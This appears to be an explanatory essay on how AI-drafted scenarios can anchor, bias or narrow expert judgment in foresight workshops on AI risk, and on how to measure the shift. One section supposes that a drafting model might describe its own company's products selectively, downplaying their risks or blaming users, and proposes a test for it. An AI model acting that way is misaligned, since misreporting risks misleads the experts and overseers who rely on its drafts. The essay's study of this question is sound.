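# How AI-drafted scenarios shift expert judgment in workshops, and how to measure the shift

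## What a scenario workshop produces and how a draft can change it

A scenario workshop is a meeting at which invited people describe several ways the future could unfold, called scenarios, and work out what each would mean for a decision someone has to make now. The oil company Shell pioneered the method in the second half of the twentieth century to prepare for energy crises, and governments have since adopted it. A scenario is not a forecast. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises organizers that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will.

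Some of these workshops now deal with harm from artificial intelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes one that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which drew on expert consultation, includes a future called "Take-Off", in which AI progress accelerates, systems with unintended goals pose severe risks, and competitors in a race neglect safety.

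Organizers increasingly ask a language model, an AI system that writes text on request, to prepare such scenarios. A draft is a scenario that a language model writes before the experts discuss it, and a pack is the set of drafts that a participant or table receives. Drafts save a good deal of work, but experts often see them before anyone has written down an opinion, so they can change what the workshop concludes.

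### Why experts deliberate, and what they produce

Statistical forecasts extend past trends and assume that the underlying system will keep working as it does now. For a harm that has never happened, there may be no trend to extend, and the knowledge that exists is spread across different experts. For example, a security researcher knows how an attack on a bank might start, and a bank supervisor knows what would fail next. Deliberation lets each correct and complete the other's account. This is why GO-Science recommends at least 8 to 12 people for building scenarios, and prefers larger and more varied groups.

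Persson, Amann and colleagues argue in *Co-Creating the Future with AI* that decision-makers are unlikely to act on scenarios they feel no ownership of. A finished report may therefore have less effect than scenarios six participants produce in an afternoon, even if the report is better written.

GO-Science's facilitator worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), gives a typical running order. Groups of four to eight people discuss the main uncertainties, vote on which matter most, and then spend about 15 minutes describing each of four futures. The whole room compares the results, and an optional last step turns the futures into advice. A workshop on AI risks often adds numerical ratings as a fourth product, alongside the votes, the descriptions and the advice.

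The list of scenarios comes first and determines which futures the group will consider. Someone always has to prune it, because there are more possible futures than any group can discuss in a day.

Workshops also produce estimates of likelihood and severity. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected both at once. For each of 24 AI risks, its experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. An expert who puts 10 points on "catastrophic" gives a 10 percent chance of harm at that level.

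A ranking then orders the risks by priority. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* does this with a chart that plots each risk by its expected severity and the likelihood of significant harm, so the most pressing risks lie toward the upper right. Some groups vote on the ranking instead of calculating it.

The final output is a set of recommendations. In the GO-Science format, participants imagine they already live in a given future. They then have ten minutes to name three things that would make today's policy work there.

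Each product of the workshop depends on the one before it. Participants estimate only the risks on their list. If a draft raises their estimate for one of those risks, they will rank it higher and make recommendations about it, and by the end of the day few of them will remember where the number came from.

### Why organizers use language models

Organizations usually have AI draft scenarios to save time and money. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe two companies whose managers could not spare the six months or more that a conventional exercise can take. They estimate that a language model cut the time for producing narratives and videos by 50 percent at Fazer, a Finnish food company, and by 40 percent at Unum, a British insurer. Two of the four authors work for those companies. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Australian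 university QUT, puts the cut in delivery costs at about 60 percent, with eight scenarios instead of four.

At Fazer and Unum, though, the model wrote its narratives after the workshop, from material the participants had already worked out. The narratives could affect how senior managers later read the scenarios, but they came too late to affect the participants' initial ideas, whereas a pack that arrives before the discussion can.

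Another reason to start with a draft is that it gives participants something to criticize. Without one, six people inventing a future may spend half an hour before anyone commits to an idea. In the main survey of the field, 12 percent of the benefits that AI users reported concerned ideas and creativity, including first drafts and getting past creative blocks, and 39 percent concerned saving time.

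That survey appears in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper by the OECD and the World Economic Forum. In mid-2025 they questioned 167 foresight practitioners (people who study possible futures professionally) in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63 percent of those users applied it to scenario development, or roughly four in ten of everyone surveyed. The white paper does not separate writing whole drafts from refining or testing a scenario, so the share who give participants AI-written drafts must be smaller. The respondents also came from the organizers' own professional networks. The survey is more than a year old, though, and use has probably grown since. The practitioners' most common reservation about AI, at 30 percent, was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output.

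*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found very few works in which a language model wrote the scenarios. In one of them, researchers generated many scenarios to explore a policy under the European Union's AI Act and later showed them to lay people, who then proposed their own policies. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using a single model to simulate a whole panel of experts, partly because that takes less time and money than a workshop.

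### What happens when participants read them

The largest set of trials tested the Time Machine, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its designers used it in six workshops with 222 participants, including hospital executives, environmentalists and non-profit staff. Each group wrote a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four broad trends, most of them from a deck of 80 cards. The tool turned these into a scenario, and participants answered yes or no to whether the scenario generated debate and whether it contributed new ideas. Across the six workshops, the share who said yes ranged from 47 to 94 percent on debate and from 50 to 100 percent on new ideas.

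The drafts got people talking, but we can't tell whether anyone judged better or worse afterwards, because nobody recorded opinions beforehand and no group did the same task without the tool. The designers also changed the prompts and the way of forming hypotheses along the way, so it is hard to say why one trial went better than another. The 100 percent comes from a trial with only 11 scenarios. One observation relevant to judgment is that participants noticed the scenarios leaned toward optimism about technology. The designers added a setting for the level of optimism, with mixed results.

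A study by Persson and colleagues came closer to the sequence that matters here. Ten managers at a Swedish municipal energy and waste company read two scenarios written with ChatGPT before choosing the ingredients for two more. In a later survey, three of the six respondents picked the scenario they had helped to make as the best picture of the future. The researchers concluded that making a scenario does not bias people toward it. But the sample was small, and three is twice what an even spread over four scenarios would give, so the result hardly rules out a bias. It also leaves open whether the two ready-made drafts influenced the scenarios that followed.

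*AI, The Princess Bride & the Classic Blunders of Foresight* describes a less successful case, a foresight consultant's anecdote about one workshop. The consultant had long used an exercise in which teams imagine a customer's day in a future scenario and then list what that customer would need. Teams normally work from four or five personas, which are short sketches of invented customers. This time ChatGPT wrote much richer personas, and an image generator made photorealistic portraits of them. Participants became attached to these invented customers and paid less attention to how the future scenarios differed. They listed fewer needs than usual, and the consultant had to hold a follow-up session.

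There was no comparison group, and the consultant had also changed other parts of the exercise, so the personas may not have caused all of the harm. The account is still useful because it raises the possibility that a draft can do harm because it is good. A check for factual errors would have found none in those personas.

### Three effects, and how they differ

The consultant wrote that participants "anchored on the personas". In everyday speech, "anchoring" covers almost any influence of early material on later thought. Measurement is easier if we separate three effects, which an invented workshop can illustrate. Forty-eight experts sit at eight tables of six. They list the risks that AI poses over the next five years and rate each for likelihood and severity. The organizers have prepared a pack of 12 machine-drafted scenarios.

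Anchoring occurs when a value or statement that someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. Suppose one draft in the invented pack mentions, without justification, a 30 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national payment system. An expert who would otherwise have said 10 percent says 18 percent. This can happen even if she thinks 30 percent is far too high and tells her table so.

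Automation bias means trusting a machine's output more, or checking it less, than it deserves. It produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, people accept a wrong item because it is in the output. For example, an AI-drafted scenario might have a regulator switch off a faulty AI system under a legal power it doesn't have, and a group that includes a lawyer might still copy the scenario onto its list. In an omission error, people miss something because the output leaves it out. The same lawyer might overlook liability for accidents because the pack of drafts looks complete and he skips the mental checklist that would normally remind him of it.

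Idea fixation means producing ideas close to examples already seen and overlooking other kinds. Five of the 12 invented drafts describe cyberattacks. After reading them, the participants at a table add four more risks of their own, all cyberattacks on new targets. Nobody thinks of the risk that hospital staff will slowly lose skills they have handed over to software.

Omission errors and idea fixation can leave the same gap in a list, but for different reasons. The lawyer stopped looking because he trusted the pack to be complete. The people at the table with the four cyberattacks kept looking, and may have known that the pack had gaps, but their ideas stayed close to its examples. A warning that the pack is incomplete might help the lawyer but not them. The persona anecdote looks more like fixation than anchoring, because people came up with a narrower range of needs.

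A single paragraph of a draft can cause three effects: anchoring, which shifts an expert's estimate; automation bias, which leads the expert to accept an item without checking it fully or at all; and fixation, which narrows the expert's search.

### Telling distortion from learning

Experts can have good reasons to change their opinions during a workshop. Suppose another expert in the invented workshop also starts at 10 percent for the payment-system attack. A draft points out that most of the country's banks depend on a single software supplier, which he had not known. The bank supervisor at his table confirms it, and he raises his estimate to 18 percent. He has learned something relevant, and a workshop should not prevent that kind of change. But the organizers' records do not distinguish it from the change made by the colleague who drifted toward an unsupported 30.

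Distortion is a change in an expert's judgment that the drafts cause but the information in them does not justify. An expert who moves toward a baseless number has been distorted even if the number later proves right, while an expert who follows good evidence to a wrong answer has not. Waiting five years to see what happens therefore won't show by itself whether the drafts distorted a judgment, even for risks where the outcome is plain.

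The simplest way to measure the shift is to compare an expert's final answer with an independent estimate, which is a judgment recorded privately before the expert sees the drafts or hears colleagues. This shows how far each person moved but not why, and discussion alone can change people's answers. Organizers therefore also need a no-draft group that does the same task without seeing the drafts. If tables with the drafts shift by eight points and tables without them shift by three, the five-point difference is probably due to the drafts, provided there are enough tables and they were assigned at random. That difference may still include both learning and distortion.

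To separate the two, organizers can vary one part of a draft and hold the rest constant. Half the experts might read the payment-system draft with a figure of 5 percent and half with a figure of 30 percent, both picked at random. Neither figure carries information, so any gap between the two groups' judgments is distortion. However, experts can reasonably move toward a figure if they believe the model had grounds for it, and a model with a good forecasting record would deserve some weight. The comparison is therefore cleanest when the experts know that the figure is arbitrary.

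A similar test works for arguments. One version of a draft gives the reason an attack is likely (the shared supplier), and another only asserts that it is likely. If both versions shift experts' judgments equally, the reason added nothing to the shift. A third version might give a flawed reason, which should persuade careful readers less than the sound one.

Lists need a different comparison. A list that resembles the pack is weak evidence that the pack influenced it, because the pack may have covered the risks that matter. The evidence is stronger when no-draft tables repeatedly name a kind of risk that tables with the pack leave out, especially if the experts who had the pack later agree that it belonged on their list.

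## Drafting AI-risk scenarios with a language model

Published methods for drafting scenarios of harm from AI take more steps than asking a chatbot for a list. Someone writes a short description of an AI system and its users, and a language model follows a structured prompt to work out the consequences in a fixed format. The model answers several times in different roles, called personas, and the whole procedure is repeated many times. Software then deletes the duplicates. Each of these steps affects which harms the experts see.

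### Six agents and a Futures Wheel

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, applied this procedure to four uses of AI. Companion chatbots were already on the market, and a soft toy that answers children's science questions was close to release. A griefbot, which imitates a dead relative using old messages, was in small trials. The "death app", a platform that would match people who want to end their lives with providers, was only a concept.

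The procedure follows the Futures Wheel, a workshop exercise in which people write a subject in the middle of a sheet of paper, ask what happens next, and then ask the same about every answer. The researchers ran it with six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap language model from OpenAI. Each copy, or agent, played a role with a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. No agent received another's answers.

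In the first round the agents listed immediate consequences of the AI use, and in the next they listed what would follow from those. The last round asked for systemic consequences, which the prompt defined as significant effects on international markets, or on public health, safety, rights or society, that can spread widely. For the companion chatbot, the agents listed "Traditional social support networks weaken globally". As an illustration, a chain leading to that consequence might start with lonely users talking to the chatbot every evening and continue with fewer calls to friends. The prompts also told the agents to state each consequence as a present certainty instead of a possibility.

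Each agent then labeled its own consequences as risks, benefits or unclear. Three researchers labeled a sample of 75 consequences by hand and found 25 risks. The agents had labeled all 25 as risks, along with only two that the researchers called unclear. Another model removed duplicates. The researchers repeated the whole process 30 times for each AI use. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After benefits and duplicates were removed, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot, and the other two uses fell in between.

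The six attitudes lowered the share of risks among the final consequences. In a pilot without them, over 90 percent were risks. With them, the share was about 37 percent for the toy and 53 percent for the griefbot. This matters less for a workshop that deals only with risks, because the procedure discards the benefits. Giving agents different attitudes also doesn't give them different knowledge about toys.

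### The same gaps in every run

The researchers sorted the risks into six categories: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. Social risks were the most common, ranging from 42 percent of the list for the death app to 78 percent for the toy, and legal risks came second. No environmental risks were listed for any of the four uses.

Running the procedure again did not help. The mix of categories hardly changed between runs, with an average similarity above 0.95, where 1 means an identical mix. The number of distinct risks also began to level off after about 20 runs. Fröhling and colleagues rightly read this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that a subject missing from the first few runs will probably be missing from the thirtieth if the prompt and model stay the same. A different model may not help either. In trial runs with GPT-5 and with Meta's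 Llama 3.3, environmental consequences were still almost entirely absent.

Language models may not be the main reason environmental risks were missing, though. The laypeople and experts who did the same exercise named none either. All four AI uses also offer some kind of personal support, where social harms come to mind first. A prompt about data centers would presumably have brought up electricity and water. Still, the two specialists who later reviewed the toy's list did point out that mass-produced AI toys add to electronic waste.

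### How the agents compared with experts

Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople filled in a Futures Wheel on a website without help. Another 18 experts and 18 laypeople could ask an AI for suggestions, through a chat window or a button. Six people from each group worked on each AI use, to match the six agents. The table shows the experts' results beside the agents' lists for the three uses that people worked on both with and without AI help.

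| AI use | Who made the list | Risks | Judged systemic | Diversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | Agents | 27 | 100% | 0.42 |
| | Experts alone | 10 | 40% | 0.34 |
| | Experts with AI | 23 | 35% | 0.33 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 32 | 97% | 0.71 |
| | Experts alone | 17 | 12% | 0.20 |
| | Experts with AI | 33 | 24% | 0.42 |
| Death app | Agents | 26 | 92% | 0.76 |
| | Experts alone | 7 | 100% | 0.53 |
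| | Experts with AI | 32 | 63% | 0.64 |

Experts working alone named far fewer risks than the agents for these three uses. The article's main text gives the experts' range as 7 to 17 risks per use, but its appendix shows 30 for the companion chatbot, compared with the agents' 25. The chatbot is the one product that most people already know.

With AI, the experts' lists grew to about the length of the agents' lists. But the experts could press a button to generate consequences, so the counts don't separate the consequences they thought of from those they accepted from the AI.

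The diversity index measures how evenly a list of risks spreads over the six categories. If *p* is the share of risks in a category, the index is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all categories, divided by ln 6. It ranges from 0, when every risk is in one category, to 1, when all six have equal numbers. When experts used AI, the index barely changed for the toy (0.34 without AI, 0.33 with it), doubled for the griefbot and rose for the death app. An organizer who fears that AI narrows experts' thinking might have expected it to fall.

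That is only mildly good news for AI assistance. A list of 32 risks is more likely to include a rare category than a list of seven, so part of the rise probably comes from length alone. The categories are also very broad. Six experts could write 20 versions of the same worry about loneliness, and they would count the same in the index as 20 different social risks.

### What the comparison leaves open

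Everyone in the experiment worked alone, so the study didn't measure the effect of discussion. In a workshop, a nurse can correct a software engineer's idea of how a hospital works, and the two may then think of a risk neither had considered. The experts were teachers, psychologists, doctors, nurses, and software and product specialists recruited through an online platform. They had relevant jobs but no stated experience of foresight. A panel that an organizer had picked for its knowledge of AI risk might do much better.

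The shares of consequences judged systemic need even more careful interpretation. The prompt told the agents to write systemic consequences and defined the term, so a high share partly shows that the model followed instructions. The agents' wording may also have raised the share. They wrote that "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload", while one expert wrote "Person will not meet someone new or socialize". A rater could decide which of these is systemic from the wording, with little thought about griefbots.

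The raters also differed, with 170 experts scoring the agents' risks and another 120 scoring the human ones. They didn't know who had written the risks, but each group saw only one kind, so neither could compare the two. The gap is also smaller in the individual ratings, since combining several ratings into a single yes or no for each risk can turn a moderate difference into a huge one. For the toy, raters judged the agents' risks systemic in 86 percent of ratings, against 68 percent for risks from people without AI. For the griefbot, the figures were 78 and 52 percent.

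The article's abstract and appendix differ on likelihood. According to the abstract, raters found the experts' risks more likely than the agents'. In the appendix, which pools experts and laypeople, the average likelihood scores on a five-point scale are nearly equal for the toy and the death app, and the agents' risks score higher for the griefbot (3.71 against 3.12). It is safer to rely on the appendix, which gives no reason to think that people working alone name more probable harms.

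Seven specialists also reviewed lists of risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app. The article calls them domain leaders, though four were doctoral candidates. They accepted about three-quarters of the risks the agents proposed as systemic and rejected others as vague, true of any AI, or hard to blame on the product. One specialist asked whether griefbots could really cause "a collapse of social cohesion".

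The specialists then added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so that no school or police officer hears of it. Another was that someone might use data about a person's grief for blackmail.

The specialists' 19 additions show that the agents' list had gaps, but they don't measure what experts know and agents don't, because the specialists had already read the list. It may have reminded them of harms they would otherwise have forgotten, or kept their attention on the subjects it covered. They also had no reason to name a risk that was already there. To learn what the specialists would have written without the list, the study would have needed to collect a private list from each of them before showing them the agents' list.

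The study does support using agents to produce a long first list quickly, then having knowledgeable people cut and extend it. Several specialists liked not having to start from scratch.

### Why drafts resemble one another

Scenarios drafted in separate sessions with one language model tend to be more alike than scenarios written by different people. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that this is mainly because every session draws on the same trained network, while each person draws on different experiences. Training merges the writing of millions of people into a single set of probabilities, and later training on human ratings concentrates those probabilities further on the answers that raters tend to like. A second cause is that each new idea in a session builds on the text before it, so early ideas influence later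 ones.

The researchers tested both causes with ideas for fitness products. Ninety-nine people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each produced ten ideas, which the researchers sorted by purpose, need met and type of product. The people covered 208 combinations of these and the model only 89. Within a single session, the model explored new categories at almost exactly the same rate as a person, but its sessions resembled one another from the first idea. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, showed even less variety in first ideas, so organizers can't count on better models to solve the problem.

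Personas can make a model's output much more varied, depending on which ones are used. When the model was given a randomly chosen ordinary persona in each session, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it covered 208 combinations, as many as people did. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164, perhaps because the model associates them with similar ideas. Ordinary personas had the drawback of keeping each session closer to its starting point.

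Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model write short titles first, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write the ideas. With both methods together, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196. A similar procedure did not help people.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared more remedies, using ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. They turned each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured a pool's diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas.

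| Source of 100 ideas (people: 200) | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting, revising and then expanding | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making its ideas "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
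| GPT-4o with a new session for each idea | 0.452 |

The bottom rows matter most for someone about to draft a pack. Opening a fresh session for every scenario gave the least variety of all, though it may seem like a way to get independent answers. A model that can see its earlier ideas can avoid repeating them, whereas a new session tends to produce the same most common idea again. Asking for bolder ideas also backfired, because many of the revised products had the same new feature, a scent.

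Measures that compare texts can make people's ideas look more diverse than they are, because people phrase the same idea in many ways, while a model often uses the same phrases for different ideas. Deng and colleagues found that this exaggerated the gap in diversity between people and a default model two- to threefold. But wording doesn't explain the whole gap. When Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rephrase all the ideas, at least 80 percent of the gap remained.

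Generating more ideas also helps, but slowly. As the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest machine idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Human ideas far from any machine idea also attracted less interest from potential buyers, so a company might not lose much by missing them. A risk workshop could lose more, because its purpose may be to find harms that nobody else thought of.

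Story plots are closer to scenarios than fitness products are. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) asked GPT-4o to write plots about adventures on other planets as ten invented authors with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity was 83 between plots by different personas, 87 between plots by the same persona, and 91 between plots the older GPT-4 wrote from one plain prompt. The most distinctive persona was a Caribbean comedy lover. The least distinctive was an entrepreneurial North American, perhaps because the model's training data contain a lot of writing from that point of view.

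None of these experiments used risk scenarios, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a pack on AI harms. As in those experiments, though, sessions probably need different starting points related to the task, such as personas with different jobs and circumstances or problems supplied by people. Terwiesch and colleagues also tried random Shakespeare sonnets, which made almost no difference.

### Starting from real incidents

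Other tools give the model more information than a short description. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three earlier ones. AHA! generates examples of how a planned AI system could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. Farsight finds news of past incidents that resemble the product a developer is building, and lets the developer edit the uses, affected groups and harms that a model proposes.

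The RiskLens system searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It compares the text of the descriptions and features such as the technology, field of use and kind of user. A language model then writes a scenario in which a similar failure affects the new product. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens picked an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simple text search instead picked one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

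Experts can look up the source of a draft of this kind, which is an advantage over one that a model writes from memory. But the evidence that it improves judgment is weak. Twenty-one people, mainly graduate students and researchers, rated their own risk assessment plans higher after using RiskLens, but no comparison group did the task without it. GPT-4o judged RiskLens's recommendations better than the text search's in 86 percent of cases, though it had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens. Incident records also cover only what has already gone wrong, so a pack based entirely on them would leave out harms without precedent.

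### What a risk model needs from a scenario

Engineers who calculate risks, for instance in nuclear power, usually break a risk down into what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A scenario can support such a calculation only if it specifies an initial event, the steps that lead to the harm, the people harmed and the period it covers. The ending has to be clear enough for two experts to agree on whether it has happened. Scenarios in a set should not overlap, or the same harm will be counted twice.

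The steps are useful because experts can estimate them one at a time. Suppose an expert in the invented workshop reads the draft about the payment system and gives a 40 percent chance that attackers using AI break into the banks' shared software supplier within five years. If they do, she gives a 50 percent chance that payments stop, and if payments stop, a 50 percent chance that they stay down for more than a day. Multiplying the three gives her an overall estimate of 10 percent. If a colleague's overall estimate is 30 percent, the two can find out which step they disagree about. If the draft had only stated that AI will cause a payment crisis, they could have compared only their totals.

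By this standard, many of the risks that Fröhling and colleagues' agents produced are headlines. "Societal inequalities deepen significantly" gives no cause, place or date, and no threshold for "significantly". The agents had worked out intermediate steps, but the cards given to raters showed only the final risk and its impact. An organizer who uses this method should keep the intermediate steps.

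Entries within a list also overlap. The companion chatbot's list has separate entries for worsening physical and mental health, a mental health decline that burdens healthcare systems, and a rise in mental health emergencies. The software kept all three because its prompt asked only for items with "exactly the same meaning". If experts gave each entry a 20 percent chance, adding up the ratings would count the same concern three times.

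### Whether a model leaves out its own faults

A language model that drafts scenarios about AI is often describing products like itself, which the company that trained it sells. It might therefore describe their risks selectively, for example by playing them down, blaming users and attackers, or leaving out failures of the model itself. None of these studies tested this hypothesis.

Companies train their models to discuss AI in the ways they choose, which could soften some harms in the scenarios the models draft. But the models were also trained on decades of novels and essays about dangerous machines, which might lead them to include too many dramatic harms and too few dull ones.

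The model's list of 21 systemic risks for the companion chatbot includes weaker social skills, leaked health information and slower innovation, but not the risk that the chatbot gives a user dangerous advice. Experts working alone did raise this risk, writing that the companion might not know how to respond in a mental health crisis or might steer someone in the wrong direction. The omission is a small hint of selectivity, but the prompt is a simpler explanation because it asked for effects on society as a whole. The same model also listed misinformation and biased content among the risks of the toy, which is a chatbot too.

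An organizer with access to models from two companies could test whether a model writes differently about its own company's assistant. Each model would draft 40 scenarios about its own company's assistant and 40 about the competitor's, using the same prompt. People who don't know which model wrote each draft would then count the drafts in which the assistant itself causes the harm.

If each model wrote 10 such drafts about its own company's assistant and 18 about the other company's, that would suggest selectivity. If both models wrote 10 about company A's assistant and 18 about company B's, the more likely explanation would be that the assistants differ, or that people have written different things about them.

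This test can't detect a blind spot that all models share, and pooling drafts from several companies' models wouldn't correct one. For that, organizers need a list that people wrote without any model.

### What the drafter has to decide

The number of drafts to show depends partly on how much time the experts have. In the invented workshop, each expert makes 24 judgments to rate 12 drafts. Rating the 47 risks from an average griefbot run would take 94 judgments, and few people would give the last ones much thought. It therefore makes sense to generate many drafts and show only some. But choosing which to show means judging which risks matter, and the experts don't see how that is done. The organizers should write down their selection rule beforehand and keep the rejected drafts, so that someone can later check what they left out.

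To vary the scenarios, organizers can sort the long list into a grid, with causes of harm (attack, accident, misuse, gradual dependence) along one side and the parts of society affected along the other, then write new prompts for the empty cells. If the organizers of the invented workshop had made such a grid, they would have noticed that five of their 12 drafts were cyberattacks. Personas should differ in occupation and experience as well as mood, and the drafts should come from at least two companies' models. It may also help to ask a few outside experts to each describe one neglected harm in a single line, which the model then develops into a scenario. This resembles the method in which students identified the problems and GPT-4o solved them.

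A draft needs enough detail to show who does what, what fails next and who is harmed. More detail than that can mislead, because a vivid story can seem more probable without being so. An invented victim's name or a photorealistic portrait, for example, adds nothing that an expert could check. Drafts should also be about the same length, or the longest may look like the most important. Before anyone reads the pack, the organizers should reword the events that the model was instructed to write as present certainties, so that "payments stop" becomes "payments could stop".

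Organizers should leave probabilities out of the first version. RiskLens shows ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency next to each scenario and lets users change them. This is convenient for a developer who wants a quick first assessment, but in an expert workshop the ratings could anchor the experts' estimates. If the organizers want the model's forecasts, they can ask for them separately, with reasons, and hand them out after the experts have recorded their own. They should also search the drafts for words such as "inevitable" and "unlikely", which imply a probability without a number.

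## Choosing when the experts see the drafts

The organizers can email the pack to the experts a week ahead, put it on the tables at the start, wait until the experts have written their own lists, or hold it back until every table has chosen its risks. According to the research summary in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), AI tends to improve each person's creative work but make different people's work more alike, and the size of this second effect depends on when the AI is introduced.

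### How examples narrow the search

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) traces research on idea fixation back to Jansson and Smith, who in 1991 gave two groups the same design problem and showed one of them an example solution. The two groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that saw the example produced designs more like it. In a further experiment, the designs of people shown an example were also less original.

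One likely cause is that an idea someone has just read comes to mind easily and keeps coming back in place of others. Similarly, people who have memorized a list and are then shown part of it recall fewer of the remaining items than if they had been shown none of it. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that a language model's output can block a person's own ideas in this way. They also doubt that telling people to think more broadly helps, because trying to avoid an idea keeps it in mind.

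Reduced effort is another likely cause. An expert who already has 12 finished scenarios has less reason to search for a thirteenth. A break might make the examples less prominent in her memory, and requiring a set number of ideas might keep up her effort. Writing her own list before seeing any drafts should help with both problems.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether AI images cause fixation. They showed 60 people with some visual design experience the same example, then asked them to sketch chatbot avatars for 20 minutes. A third worked without help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney. The researchers' statistical model implies that sketches repeated about 24 percent of the example's 14 main features without help, 33 percent with image search and 35 percent with Midjourney. The Midjourney group's ideas were also less original.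 They were somewhat fewer and less varied too, but the evidence for that is weaker, and the drop in number disappeared after the researchers adjusted for sketching time. Image search did about as much harm, so the harm may come from looking at pictures in general and not from AI in particular.

AI text can improve people's ideas while making them more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, others for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Readers rated the stories by people with up to five ideas 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful (suitable for the audience and publishable) than the unaided ones. But stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to one another and to the AI's ideas. The increase in similarity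 was modest, about a tenth of the range found among unaided stories. It was nearly as large when people could request five ideas as when they could request one, so adding more drafts to a workshop's pack may not keep experts from fixating on the AI's ideas.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a larger effect in 2025, when they asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where they work, reports that 94 percent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with other people's. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people without ChatGPT were all different. Over five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons.

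In both studies, people made their own requests to the model and still ended up with similar ideas. In the invented workshop, all 48 experts would read the same 12 drafts, so the eight tables' lists might be even more alike. A facilitator looking at only one table wouldn't notice this, because its list could still look varied.

### When AI examples add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. For each of up to five objects, volunteers ranked some example ideas by creativity and then wrote one new idea. The source of the examples changed from object to object. In the comparison condition they all came from people, and in the others a few or many came from ChatGPT.

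Showing many AI examples made the collected ideas more diverse, though not more creative. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the gain in diversity was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Showing only a few AI examples had little or no effect.

This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's because the two experiments used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser found that AI examples made people's ideas more alike than those of a group that saw no examples. In the comparison condition of Ashkinaze and colleagues, people saw six ideas at a time, mostly from earlier participants, who had themselves seen the ideas of people before them. Over chains of 20 people, these ideas grew more alike. Showing people many AI ideas made their ideas more varied than in that condition, apparently by interrupting the convergence.

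Experts who have just sat down at a workshop are more like Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers, while a group that has spent half an hour on cyberattacks is more like one of the chains. A pack could bring new subjects to that group. Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed people AI ideas they hadn't asked for, as a pack would. But those ideas were short suggestions for using a bottle, and a page-long scenario may be harder to stop thinking about.

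Results in this field vary a lot. In the meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), more than 80 percent of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average result is a poor guide to any one workshop. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of diversity for covering only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI systems and users.

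### Writing first, then consulting the model

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied only when participants could use GPT-4. Sixty people had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as "urine can make a jellyfish sting worse". Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to save at least three ideas of their own.

People who started with the model ended closer to its suggestions than people who started alone, with an average similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65. They also reported less ownership of the result (3.97 against 4.99 out of 7). Their confidence in their own creativity fell during the task, while the other group's hardly changed. They wrote fewer ideas (3.9 against 5.6 on average), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Individual lists were about equally diverse in both groups.

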